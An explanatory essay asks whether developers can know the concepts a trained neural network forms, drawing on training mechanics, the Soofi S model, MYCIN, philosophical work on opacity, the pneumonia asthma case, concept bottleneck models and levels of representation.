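# Can developers know the concepts a learned model forms from human data?

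## What developers choose and what training produces

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by doing arithmetic with a large collection of stored numbers, its *weights*. The weights start at random values, and a training procedure, rather than a person, adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good enough to use. A network trained this way is a *learned model*. By contrast, people deliberately specify the parts and categories of an *engineered system*, such as a payroll program or an old-style expert system. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are learned models that train mainly by predicting text.

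During training, a model learns to group its inputs, such as city names or photographs that contain a curved edge. Such a grouping is roughly a *concept* if the model applies it across many inputs and uses it in its processing. Developers don't specify these concepts beforehand, and the trained model doesn't come with a list of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside trained networks, try to identify them afterwards.

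### The developers' decisions

Companies seldom publish everything they decided about a model. Soofi S, a German and English language model from a publicly funded German consortium, is an exception, and Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, set out the decisions in detail. The main ones fit in a small table. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.)

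| What developers choose | What the Soofi team chose |
| --- | --- |
| Data | About 27 trillion tokens of web text, synthetic text, code, mathematics and German, with a count for each source |
| Architecture | 52 layers, a working vector of 2,688 numbers per token, room for 31.6 billion weights |
| Training objective | Predict the next token |
| Learning procedure | The AdamW optimizer, about 25 million tokens per step, a learning rate that starts near 0.001 and later falls to 0.00001 |

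The team used an existing Nvidia architecture unchanged, partly because standard software could already run it fast. Its full specification is twenty lines long and lists the number of layers, the width of each part and so on. None of the lines concerns cities, negation or anything else the model might come to distinguish. Training sets the model's 31.6 billion values. The team can print any of them to full precision, but it did not choose them or the categories the model would build out of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

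Developers still have a good deal of influence. The Soofi team wanted a model that was strong in German, so it raised the German share of the data pool to 15.3 percent for the second phase of training, and the model got the highest German scores among the fully open models in the team's comparison. But choosing the mixture doesn't settle finer details, such as whether the model forms one concept of a contract for both German and English or a separate one for each.

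The team also would not have seen which concepts the model was forming during the run. Its main charts tracked the learning rate, the size of the prediction error, the overall size of the adjustments computed from that error, and the speed of the machines. The team added a last stage of 11,920 steps, then discarded the result because test scores had not clearly improved.

### One step of training

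Suppose the training text contains "the ship sailed into the harbor", and the model has received every word before the last. It returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including 0.05 for "harbor". The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, which is about 3.0 here. The error would have been about 0.7 at a probability of 0.5, and zero at a probability of 1.

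The procedure then works backwards through the network and calculates, for each weight separately, how fast the error would rise if that weight grew a little. This slope says which way to move the weight. In the plainest version of the method,

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

so with a learning rate of 0.001 and a slope of 0.4, a weight of 0.5000 becomes 0.4996. AdamW, the version the Soofi team used, also scales each weight's move by a running record of its recent slopes. Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, compares the process to turning a lot of knobs, each by an amount that depends on the error. After the step, "harbor" is slightly more probable in that context, and a great many other predictions have shifted slightly too.

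In practice, a training step combines many predictions before changing the model's weights. For Soofi S, each step covered 3,072 passages of 8,192 tokens, and the main run took just over a million steps.

The error specifies little about which concepts the model should form. It indicates only that "harbor" should have been more probable. An adjustment could raise that probability by linking ships to ports, strengthening the stock phrase "into the harbor", or favoring nouns after "the". Any of these can reduce the error, and in practice one training step does some of each.

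*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, includes an example with measurements. The company took a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate, and broke the resulting adjustment to the model into labeled parts. These included arithmetic and pirate talk, but also encouraging language and transitional phrases that begin with "So", which nobody had set out to teach.

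### What counts as human data

The examples come from people in three main forms. The largest by far is text people wrote for their own purposes. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another fully open language model, lists 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and similar "natural" material for the main stage of training.

The second form is labels, as when someone records that a photograph shows a beagle. Labeling is the clearest case of people giving categories to a model, and even then the model forms others. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spent about five years examining an image classifier called Inception V1 and described his findings in an interview included in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. People had labeled the training photographs with the names of animals and objects. Olah found units in the network that respond to curves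 and floppy ears, and separate units for long-snouted dogs facing left and facing right, though the labels didn't include which way a dog was facing.

Developers use ratings later, when they turn a text predictor into an assistant. A worker picks the better of two answers, and further training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Anthropic lists this kind of preference selection among the jobs it gives crowd workers in its September 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

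Some of the "human data" was written by other models. The same documentation lists synthetic data alongside material from the internet, and the Soofi team used synthetic text as well. Much of this text derives indirectly from people, since the models that generated it were trained on human writing. But a model could also learn regularities from it that come from the earlier model.

### Inside the network

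The weights stay fixed once training ends. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes from the weights and a particular input, so they change with every input. Olah compares the weights to a compiled program, which is ones and zeros with the programmer's names removed, and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. An investigator needs each to make sense of the other.

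Networks do their arithmetic in *layers*, one after another. Many layers consist of *neurons*. A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function to produce a single number. In Soofi S, this function turns a negative sum into zero and squares a positive one.

In a language model the layers communicate through the *residual stream*, a running vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token of the text. A layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in:

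vector after layer 10 = vector after layer 9 + what layer 10 computed

The vector at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. A layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

Researchers often look for concepts in these vectors as *directions*. A toy vector with three numbers is enough to show how this works. Take the activation (2, 0, 1) and read it along the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6), which means multiplying position by position and adding up:

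2 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2

A second input produces the activation (0, 3, −1), and the same reading gives

0 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 + (−1) × 0.6 = −0.6

One input has a high reading and the other a low one, so the direction separates them. The 3 in the second vector is the largest number in either vector, but it doesn't affect the reading because the direction has a zero in that position. A third input with the activation (0, 0, 3) has a reading of 1.8, which groups it with the first input, although its first number alone would group it with the second. A concept can therefore be spread over many positions without showing up clearly in any one of them.

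The idea that concepts correspond to directions in this way is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues judge it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite counterexamples. A simpler reason for caution is that even a direction picked at random gives each input a number, and a threshold on that number will sort the inputs into high and low.

### Grown more than built

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". The essay credits the saying to Olah and compares the systems to a plant or a bacterial colony. A gardener picks the species, supplies water and light and puts up a trellis, but still can't predict the plant's exact shape. In Olah's version, the architecture is the trellis and the training objective is the light. At the Council on Foreign Relations,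 Amodei used a child's developing brain as the comparison instead.

The saying makes two claims. The first is that developers set the conditions for training, and the internal mechanisms form under those conditions without anyone placing them. This follows from how a training step works, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) similarly distinguishes the rules of training, which the company designs, from the behaviors that emerge, which it doesn't. The second claim is that the result is hard to predict or explain. This describes the present state of knowledge and could stop being true. Amodei expects it to, and would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in models within five to ten years.

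Trott likes the metaphor but complains that it doesn't convey what people don't understand. Stated literally, developers know the objective, the procedure and the value of every weight, but they don't know in advance which abilities will develop, and they can't read off from the weights how the model carries those abilities out. The plant comparison also makes things look worse than they are in one respect, because a developer can inspect every part of a network and repeat a run with one part removed, while a gardener can't do the equivalent with a living plant.

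The boundary between what developers choose and what training produces can also move. OpenAI trained small language models with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had a few dozen connections instead of the usual thousands. One task was to close a piece of Python text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the most readable models, the researchers could isolate a small circuit for this, in which one position of the residual stream carries single quotes and another carries double quotes. The researchers chose the sparsity, but training determined those positions, so they had to search for them. Setting more weights to zero also made a model of a given size less capable.

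Goodfire wants to choose which lessons a model takes from each example, so that a model could learn the arithmetic in an example without also learning its pirate talk. The company has an obvious interest in the idea, and it says its methods so far shape only relatively simple behaviors. But its description of normal practice is hard to dispute. Developers train a model, test it, change the setup and train again, so they find out what the model has learned only after training it.

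### The question in three parts

Whether developers can know a model's concepts is really three questions: whether a given concept is present in the model, what it means, and whether the list of known concepts is complete.

If passages about contracts read above 1 along the earlier direction (0.8, 0, 0.6) and other passages read below 1, that is evidence that the activations hold something that tracks contracts, although the team would still have to check whether the model uses it. The team still wouldn't know what the direction means, because the readings might follow contracts, legal language in general, promises, or just the word "hereby". These all occur together in ordinary contracts, so the team would need passages that contain some of these without the others, such as a promise between friends or a court ruling with no contract in it. Completeness is even harder to establish, because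 a team could settle presence and meaning for contracts and a thousand other concepts and still have no idea how many it had missed.

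## What makers of engineered systems know, and why trainers know less

Someone who writes a payroll program can usually say what its parts are for. The program has a variable for overtime hours because the programmer needed to pay overtime, and the variable had that job before the program first ran. Nobody gave the concepts inside a learned model a job in this way, which suggests a short argument about what developers know:

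1. Whoever puts a part into a system on purpose knows what the part is for.
2. The developers of a learned model did not put its concepts in.
3. So the developers lack the knowledge of those concepts that comes from having put them in.

The argument from making doesn't show that developers can't know the concepts at all, though people often conclude this from it. Its first premise describes one way to gain knowledge and doesn't rule out others. The new owner of an old house didn't install its wiring, but can still find out which fuse serves the kitchen by pulling fuses one at a time.

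The idea behind the first premise dates from 1710, when the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico wrote that "the criterion and rule of the true is to have made it". Vico was arguing against Descartes, who had looked for certainty in ideas that the mind perceives clearly. Vico thought clear perception wasn't enough, because the mind perceives itself but did not make itself. He thought people could fully know mathematics because they had constructed it, and he later extended the point to laws, customs and the rest of civil life.

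Vico's principle is stronger than the first premise, because it also rules out proper knowledge of anything we did not make. It would mean that developers could never properly know a model's concepts, and also that astronomers could never properly know the orbits of the planets. The implication about astronomers seems a good reason to keep the weaker premise.

Someone can learn what a part does without having placed it. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of Sussex University used software to design a circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. The software rearranged the components over thousands of rounds until the circuit worked almost perfectly. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* reports that the circuit had fewer components than an engineer would have used, and that several of the ones it needed were not connected to the rest. Thompson took the circuit apart and,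 after several experiments, worked out that the unconnected components affected their neighbors through small fluctuations in the local electrical fields. The same layout failed on another batch of components.

### A system whose authors chose its terms

MYCIN, a medical program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, is about as favorable a case for the first premise as one could pick. It asked a physician questions about a patient with an infection, worked out which organisms were likely, and recommended drugs. Its medical knowledge consisted of about 500 if-then rules. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* prints one of them, RULE036, in both LISP code and English. Under this rule, if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

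The program attached a certainty factor to each fact, from −1 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. A rule's premise was only as certain as its weakest part, and the program scaled the conclusion to match. Suppose the stain is certain at 1.0, the rod shape has 0.9, and growth without oxygen has only 0.5. The premise then gets 0.5, and the rule contributes

0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

in favor of *Bacteroides*.

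People wrote every term in this rule. Usually a medical expert stated a piece of knowledge in English and a programmer translated it into LISP. The categories came from microbiology, and MYCIN could use them to explain its reasoning. When it asked whether the laboratory had added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture, a physician could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. The rule showed that the answer would help decide whether an organism was a contaminant. MYCIN acquired new terms only when somebody added them, so a team that wanted to know its concepts could start from a complete list of its terms.

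Even the people who wrote MYCIN's rules had not written down everything. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a Stanford report on the system, points out that the rules compress a deeper understanding of disease, and that only this understanding can justify them. RULE036 links three observations to a bacterium without explaining why they go together. MYCIN also asked physicians whether the dose of an earlier drug had been "adequate", and its rules were written on the assumption that the physician and the expert meant the same thing by that word.

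Some experts told the team that writing their knowledge as rules helped them formalize their own view of the field and made their decisions more consistent. This gives Vico some support, although it means that the experts didn't just copy finished knowledge into the program.

### What authorship does not guarantee

The first premise is about what a part is for, not whether it does that job, and early AI researchers sometimes confused the two. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained about programmers who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he wrote that a programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" and is the person most likely to be fooled. He advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could be convinced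 that it implemented some part of understanding.

The same test works on RULE036. Replacing GRAMNEG with G0034 throughout MYCIN would not change the program's conclusions. The name GRAMNEG is still justified because a laboratory stains a sample, somebody looks at the result, and a physician types it in. A loop called UNDERSTAND has no comparable support, so its name reflects only what the programmer hoped it would do.

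A careful version of the first premise is therefore that the maker knows what a part is *meant* to do. Engineers still have to test what it actually does. A learned model has an advantage in this one respect, because its internal parts start with names like G0034, and no descriptive label can mislead anyone until a researcher adds one.

People who write a program may also be unable to follow it while it runs. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that matter for justifying its result. The process is *essentially* opaque to the person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys' examples are scientific computer simulations. People chose every equation in them, but the simulations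 run so fast, and in so many steps, that no person or group could retrace them in practice.

Humphreys uses an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer tracks every molecule in a glass of water and prints out all the positions. The printout includes turbulence and temperature but doesn't mark them, so a reader would have to know what to look for. Physicists know because they already had those concepts. But in some simulations of many interacting agents, researchers have to invent a new description for the patterns that appear.

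Opacity in this sense is common outside AI. A March 2026 post on the blog Crooked Timber observes that human minds are often opaque to one another. It treats this mainly as a practical matter of weighing the value of a result against the effort of checking the steps that led to it. Humphreys defines opacity relative to a person and a time, so a process can become less opaque as people learn more about it.

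A programmer who writes a weather simulation can't follow the run but knows that one variable stands for air pressure, because the programmer gave it that meaning. A developer who trains a network also has trouble following the run, and starts without assigned meanings for the variables inside. This lack of assigned meanings, rather than the difficulty of following the run, distinguishes trainers from other programmers.

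### Why the method does not reveal the result

Developers usually can't work out what their training method will produce, even though they know the method completely. Stein and Raidl (2026) explain why in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. They define *learning opacity* as a lack of understanding of how a network's weights evolve during training. They trace it to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems: sensitivity to starting conditions, feedback, and sensitivity to the surroundings, which for a network means the training data. Limited access can't be the cause, because a researcher with the code, the settings and the data has a complete and accurate description of the process.

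Their example of the first property is a formula from population biology:

next value = 4 × current value × (1 − current value)

If the first value is 0.51, the next two are 0.9996 and about 0.0016. If it is 0.52, they are 0.9984 and about 0.0064. The two sequences are still close at this point, but after ten rounds the first is at 0.53 and the second at 0.996. The rule is short, but someone who knows the starting value only roughly soon can't predict the sequence.

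Feedback arises because the adjustment to each weight depends on all the other weights, which are changing as well. A toy network with two weights, *a* and *b*, is enough to see it. The network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and training should make it return the input unchanged. For an input of 1 the error is (*ab* − 1)², and the slopes are

slope for *a* = 2*b*(*ab* − 1)

slope for *b* = 2*a*(*ab* − 1)

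Each slope contains the other weight. If training starts at *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.1, the slopes are −0.16 and −3.2, so *b* at first moves twenty times as fast as *a*, and with small steps the weights end near 2.06 and 0.49. If the same training starts at *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 2, they end near 0.49 and 2.06. If it starts at 0.5 and 0.5, they end at 1 and 1. All three networks do the job perfectly, and neither the data nor the error measure favors one over the others.

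In this toy example, a little algebra predicts the final weights. Stein and Raidl report that researchers struggle to find any tractable theory of how weights change in realistic networks, and suggest that feedback may be one reason. Researchers therefore generalize from experiments, which have the usual weaknesses, including tests that favor the result the experimenter hopes for.

Stein and Raidl emphasize the recipe for drawing a network's initial random weights more than the exact values. In one study they cite, a network failed to train with one recipe but trained with another that differed in a single parameter. In another, the choice of recipe changed the test error by up to 12 percentage points. They also cite a 2017 experiment in which Koh and Liang altered one training image so slightly that people couldn't see the change. The resulting model gave a different answer on 16 of 30 test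 images.

These findings concern speed, error rates and predictions, not which concepts a network formed. They make it likely that concepts can vary between runs too, but showing this requires separate evidence, such as the finding that researchers extract partly different features from networks that differ only in their random start. The altered image was a deliberate attack, so it shows how sensitive training can be at worst, not how much a typical image matters.

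Stein and Raidl also suggest that some opacity may be irreducible, and that searching for ways to reduce it, other than building interpretable methods from the outset, "might be a pipe dream". Their argument doesn't support this conclusion, because it concerns how hard it is to anticipate and explain the course of training. A researcher can study a finished network to learn what it does, much as Thompson studied the finished circuit without a theory of how the software had arrived at it.

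Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network has *inference-opacity* if experts can't tell by inspecting it why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It has *training-opacity* if they can't tell how its weights resulted from its training data. Søgaard then tests five properties that people have blamed for opacity. Each test adds one property to a model that everyone can follow, such as a small decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions), to see whether the model becomes hard to follow.

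| Property | What it means | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Very many weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Works with graded numbers | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Effects don't simply add up | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Internal variables have no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Learns from small batches, in some order | No | Yes, unless the order provably makes no difference |

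Size alone can make a system hard to understand. A flowchart with six questions is clear, but one with a million is not, even if each question is just as simple. A network's parts can also be arranged in many equivalent ways. Ten neurons in a layer can be put in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 different orders, and if their connections move with them, the network computes exactly the same thing. An engineer who chooses where to put the overtime variable can tell colleagues where it is, whereas a neuron's position in its layer is arbitrary.

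Instrumentality matters most for the argument from making because it restates that argument's second premise, that nobody assigned the internal variables a meaning. Søgaard denies that this makes a model opaque. Physicists multiply volume by density and call the product mass, and a flowchart that uses mass is no harder to follow than one that uses volume. If this is right, large networks are opaque mostly because of their size, and the absence of a designer matters less than it seems.

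That example is easier than most, though, because people already understand mass. Suppose a computer sorts customers into five clusters by numerical distance. An analyst can explain that a customer landed in cluster 3 because its center was the nearest, and still have no idea what the people in cluster 3 have in common. Such a model is transparent by Søgaard's definition, since the analyst can explain why an input got a certain output. But the analyst still has to find out what the group means, and knowing a designer's intention would have helped with that.

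The two papers also disagree about training. Søgaard holds that what led a network to its final state is inaccessible without the training history "but not in its presence", while Stein and Raidl think that the opacity remains even with full access. The answer depends largely on what one expects from a record. The main run of Soofi S, the German and English model, took just over a million steps and could adjust 31.6 billion weights at each, so a full log would contain about 30 quadrillion entries. A researcher could use the log to look up what happened to any weight at any step. But nobody could read it all, and the researcher would be in the same position as Weinberg's reader with the glass of water.

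### What developers can do instead

Developers have one large advantage over people who study brains or the weather. Søgaard notes that everything a network computes is explicit and could in theory be printed out, and contrasts this with a doctor, Mary, who by chance has only seen sleep apnea in patients with bushy eyebrows. She diagnoses it in Eric, who has bushy eyebrows and sleeps badly. Mary may not know whether his eyebrows influenced her, her memory of earlier patients has faded, and nobody can repeat her career without those patients.

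Researchers can try all of this with a network. They can change only the eyebrows in a photograph and compare the outputs. They can switch off one part of the network, see what changes, then restore it and try another. They can also remove the patients with bushy eyebrows from the training data and retrain from the same starting weights, though this is slow and expensive for a large model. Stein and Raidl see full access as the main difference between a network and a complex system in nature, whose state scientists can never measure exactly.

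A simple experiment of this type revealed a shortcut that nobody on the team had designed. According to Nautilus, Dhruv Batra's group at Virginia Tech worked with a network that answered questions about pictures and could look at only a small patch at a time, so the researchers could record where it looked. When they asked whether a window had drapes, the network started at the bottom of the picture and stopped if it found a bed, instead of looking for a window. In the training pictures, windows with drapes were probably often in bedrooms.

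Full access gives developers excellent tools, but they still have to work out what to look for. Batra's group, for example, learned about beds because it had asked about drapes. Investigators of a trained network choose where to look, so they can miss something more easily than an engineer who can go through a parts list item by item.

### A rule that nobody designed

In the mid-1990s a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tell the story. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one set of patients they scored 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each item of information a weight and adds up the results. (The score is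 the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived, so guessing would get 0.5.)

The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules from the same kind of records. The rules were less accurate, but people could read them, and one was alarming:

HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)

According to this rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die than others. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A program that used the rule to decide who should go home would have sent away patients who needed that care.

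The asthma rule resembles one of MYCIN's in form, but it came from training rather than from an expert. A doctor could still understand it at a glance and strike it out. By contrast, nobody can follow a large simulation in detail, even though people designed it. Whether a system was designed is therefore a separate question from whether people can read it. Even with a readable rule, the doctor couldn't explain it without knowing how hospitals treated asthmatics.

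The team reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up this pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too", though nobody had found it inside a network. They could probably have fixed it in the networks by removing the asthma entry from the data or retraining without asthmatics, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received intensive treatment and looked safe. The team used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

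Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 items of information on each, and used a method that is both learned and readable. It produces a separate curve for each item and adds the values up:

risk score = baseline + value for age + value for asthma + …

The model also included ten terms for pairs of items, such as age together with cancer. A score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of death of about 10 percent. The age curve adds 0.35 for an 86-year-old, so if the other values were zero, the score would rise to −1.85 and the risk to about 13.6 percent. A doctor can check this with a calculator. The model was slightly more accurate than the alternatives tested, at 0.857 against 0.843 for logistic regression, but the comparison did not include a neural network.

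The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, which the 1990s project had not noticed. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract on this work, Caruana says that the old neural network had probably learned similar things about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew at the time because the rule learner had no rules about them. The readable rules had exposed only one of the network's likely mistakes, and correcting only that one would have left the others in place.

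Even in the new model, Caruana and colleagues could see the curves clearly but not always explain them. The curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86, and they could only guess at the causes, perhaps retirement for the first jump and perhaps different treatment of very old patients for the second. The curve for heart rate puzzled them until they found that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because hospital staff had recorded every normal rate as zero.

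A person had chosen the word "asthma", and it had a clear meaning in the patients' records. In the model, it also stood for something like "likely to get intensive care". Caruana said in an interview with NCMJ that every model trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the purpose at hand. So a familiar label on an input is weak evidence of how the model uses that input.

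The same paper also supports Søgaard's point about size. Caruana and colleagues used their method on a second problem, predicting which patients would return to a hospital within 30 days, with 3,956 items of information per patient. The resulting model had 4,456 terms, each as readable as those in the first model. They discussed only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

### Building the concepts in

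If developers lack a designer's knowledge because they did not choose a model's concepts, they could try choosing some. A *concept bottleneck model* does this in two stages. The first takes the input, say an X-ray of a knee, and predicts a set of concepts that people have picked, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint. The second stage sees only those predictions and works out the final answer, for example how severe the arthritis is. The developers need training images that people have labeled for each concept as well as for severity. They can train both stages together on a combined error:

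total error = error on severity + λ × error on the concepts

The number λ sets how much the concepts count. Training still determines how the first stage recognizes a bone spur, but the developers know where the bone-spur prediction is and what it is meant to represent. A doctor who disagrees with the prediction can overrule it and see how the final answer changes. In *From Found to Designed*, Shani (2026) credits Koh and colleagues (2020) with showing that such models can be easier to interpret and correct, for both images and data in tables.

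The weak point is *leakage*, in which a named concept carries information that its name doesn't cover. Predictions are usually graded scores between 0 and 1, and a graded score has room for more than a yes or a no. Suppose that fluid in the knee also affects severity, but the developers left it off their list. The first stage could learn these scores for bone spurs:

| | Fluid | No fluid |
| --- | --- | --- |
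| Bone spurs | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| No bone spurs | 0.20 | 0.05 |

If a score above 0.5 counts as "bone spurs", the first stage is right every time. But a flexible enough second stage can distinguish all four values of the score and so recover whether there is fluid. The model then uses a concept nobody named, the presence of fluid, which is encoded in the bone spur score.

Training can favor this leakage. With the logarithmic error from the "harbor" example, a correct answer adds about 0.05 to the error at a confidence of 0.95 and about 0.22 at 0.80. Using the less confident score to signal fluid therefore adds about 0.17 × λ to the combined error in each such case. If the information about fluid reduces the error on severity by more than that on average, the combined error falls, and training will tend to move the weights toward leakage. A larger λ increases the added error but doesn't rule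 out leakage.

Leakage also undermines the corrections that make these models attractive. A doctor who sees bone spurs and changes the score from 0.20 to 1 also erases the information about fluid that the score carried, so the final answer can shift for a reason the doctor can't see. In McDermott's terms, BONE SPURS has become a wishful mnemonic, and G0034 would be a less misleading name until someone tests what information the score carries.

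Developers can reduce the problem by rounding each score to 0 or 1, or by training the second stage on the human labels alone so that it can't learn the code. Even after rounding, a pattern of mistakes across many concepts can still carry some information. Both methods may also make the model less accurate if the list of concepts leaves out something that matters, since the leaked information was useful. The developers then have to extend the list or accept the lower accuracy. With a concept bottleneck, developers know where certain concepts are supposed to be, but they still have to check what is actually there, as in any other network.

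Shani wants developers of large language models to treat concepts as a design decision, like the choice of tokens or memory, instead of searching for them afterwards. The paper lays out possible approaches and reports no experiments of its own. It sorts existing work by when concepts enter and by whether they come from the model's own representations or an outside source, such as a database of facts. Developers can put concepts into the training objective, for instance by having the model predict a meaning that several phrasings share. This takes fairly little effort but leaves the inside of the model as opaque as before. Concepts built into the architecture would be easy to locate and edit, but would require a more drastic redesign. Developers can also introduce concepts while the model generates text, which slows it down, or look for them after training, which in Shani's view offers the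 weakest guarantee that the concepts researchers find are really there.

Choosing concepts for a language model is much harder than choosing them for a model that reads knee X-rays. An arthritis specialist can list most of what matters in an X-ray, but a language model has to handle subjects as varied as tax law, sarcasm and recipes. Shani recognizes that concepts imposed from outside could erase distinctions the model would otherwise have learned, and that a list of separate concepts doesn't by itself provide rules for combining them. No shared benchmark exists yet for comparing the approaches.

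The most basic open problem in Shani's paper applies to both designed and discovered concepts. Shani writes that the field lacks criteria for telling whether a model encodes a concept or only a feature that correlates with it. Even a part of the architecture that developers reserve for "contract" could end up tracking only legal language.

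## What counts as a concept in a model

Nobody can supply the criteria that Shani finds missing without first settling what a concept is, and researchers use the word in at least four ways. For a language model and the concept of a contract, the standards run roughly from weak to strong:

1. A researcher can read from the model's activations whether a passage is about a contract.
2. The model itself uses that information, so changing it changes the output in a predictable way.
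3. The model can sort new cases, including kinds of contract that never came up in training, and draw some of the right conclusions about them.
4. The model has a structured representation of contracts that stays stable from one text to the next, fits into a hierarchy (a lease is a contract, and a contract is an agreement) and combines freely with other concepts, as in "a contract between two ghosts".

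The order of these standards is only rough, because a model's ability to sort new cases describes its behavior and does not show what happens inside it. A model can meet some of the standards and fail others, so whether "the model has the concept of a contract" is true depends on which standard the speaker means.

### Information, format and use

The two weakest standards concern *representations*, internal states that stand for something. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the term and sorts its uses into three levels.

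| Level | A state represents something if it... | Evidence required | What the level misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Information | depends on that thing statistically, and not by accident | A correlation or similar link | Errors, and which of many correlated things the state stands for |
| 2. Usable | holds information relevant to the system's goals, in a form the system could use | A simple decoder, usually a linear one, can recover the information | Whether the system does use it |
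| 3. Used | affects later processing or behavior | Usually an intervention: researchers change the state and see the expected effect | Information that will matter only later |

Level 1 is very permissive. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are, and every layer of a neural network represents the network's input.

Information can also be present in a form that is hard to use. Suppose one number in a network, *x*, is 1 if the seller has signed a contract and 0 if not, and another, *y*, does the same for the buyer. Together they settle whether exactly one party has signed, but no reading along a direction can recover this. Such a reading computes *ax* + *by* for some fixed *a* and *b* and compares the result with a threshold *t*. To pick out the half-signed contracts, it would need

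*a* > *t* and *b* > *t* (one signature)

0 ≤ *t* and *a* + *b* ≤ *t* (no signatures, or two)

The first line makes *a* + *b* greater than 2*t*, which is at least as large as *t* because *t* isn't negative, so the second line can't hold as well. A layer with two neurons solves the problem by computing

max(0, *x* − *y*) + max(0, *y* − *x*)

This value is 1 if exactly one party has signed and 0 otherwise. The layer computed it from *x* and *y* alone, so it added no information, but a simple decoder can now read what was previously only implicit in them.

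The choice of level also determines whether a system can be wrong. One region of the human brain responds strongly to faces, and people sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. If the region responded identically to faces and outlets, then at Level 1 it would represent "a face or something like a face" and would never make a mistake. Researchers can call the response to an outlet an error only if they assume that the region's function is to find people. This kind of assumption is hard to specify for language models. Almost any property of a text helps to predict some word, so requiring information to be "useful" rules out very little.

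The evidence about faces is good for Level 3. Electrical stimulation of the region makes people see face-like images, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. Baker and colleagues want the same kind of evidence for language models: changing an internal state should change the output in the way expected from the state's supposed content. But even when researchers prove that a system uses an internal state, it can be unclear what the state represents. Biologists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the snap at prey, and they still debate whether it represents "frog food" or "small moving objects".

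Level 3 isn't always the best choice, either. Someone who has memorized a foreign phrase by its sound alone has stored information they can barely use until they learn the language. Similarly, a developer who plans to train a model further may care about information the model holds but doesn't yet use.

When the team polled visitors to its poster at a 2024 conference, some researchers said they applied a stricter level in their thinking than in their publications, and none said the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that readers should check what evidence supports a paper's use of the word "represents".

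### The human standard

Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a concept is, even in people. The encyclopedia article *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) describes three main views. The first, the default view in cognitive science, is that concepts are mental representations. The second is that they are abilities, so that having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. The third is that they are abstract objects, the meanings that words express.

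The ability view is the easiest to apply to a model, because a developer can test the model on new cases without looking inside it. Critics object that the view explains little about the processes behind the ability. That is a serious drawback for developers, who often want to know what the model will do in cases they haven't tested.

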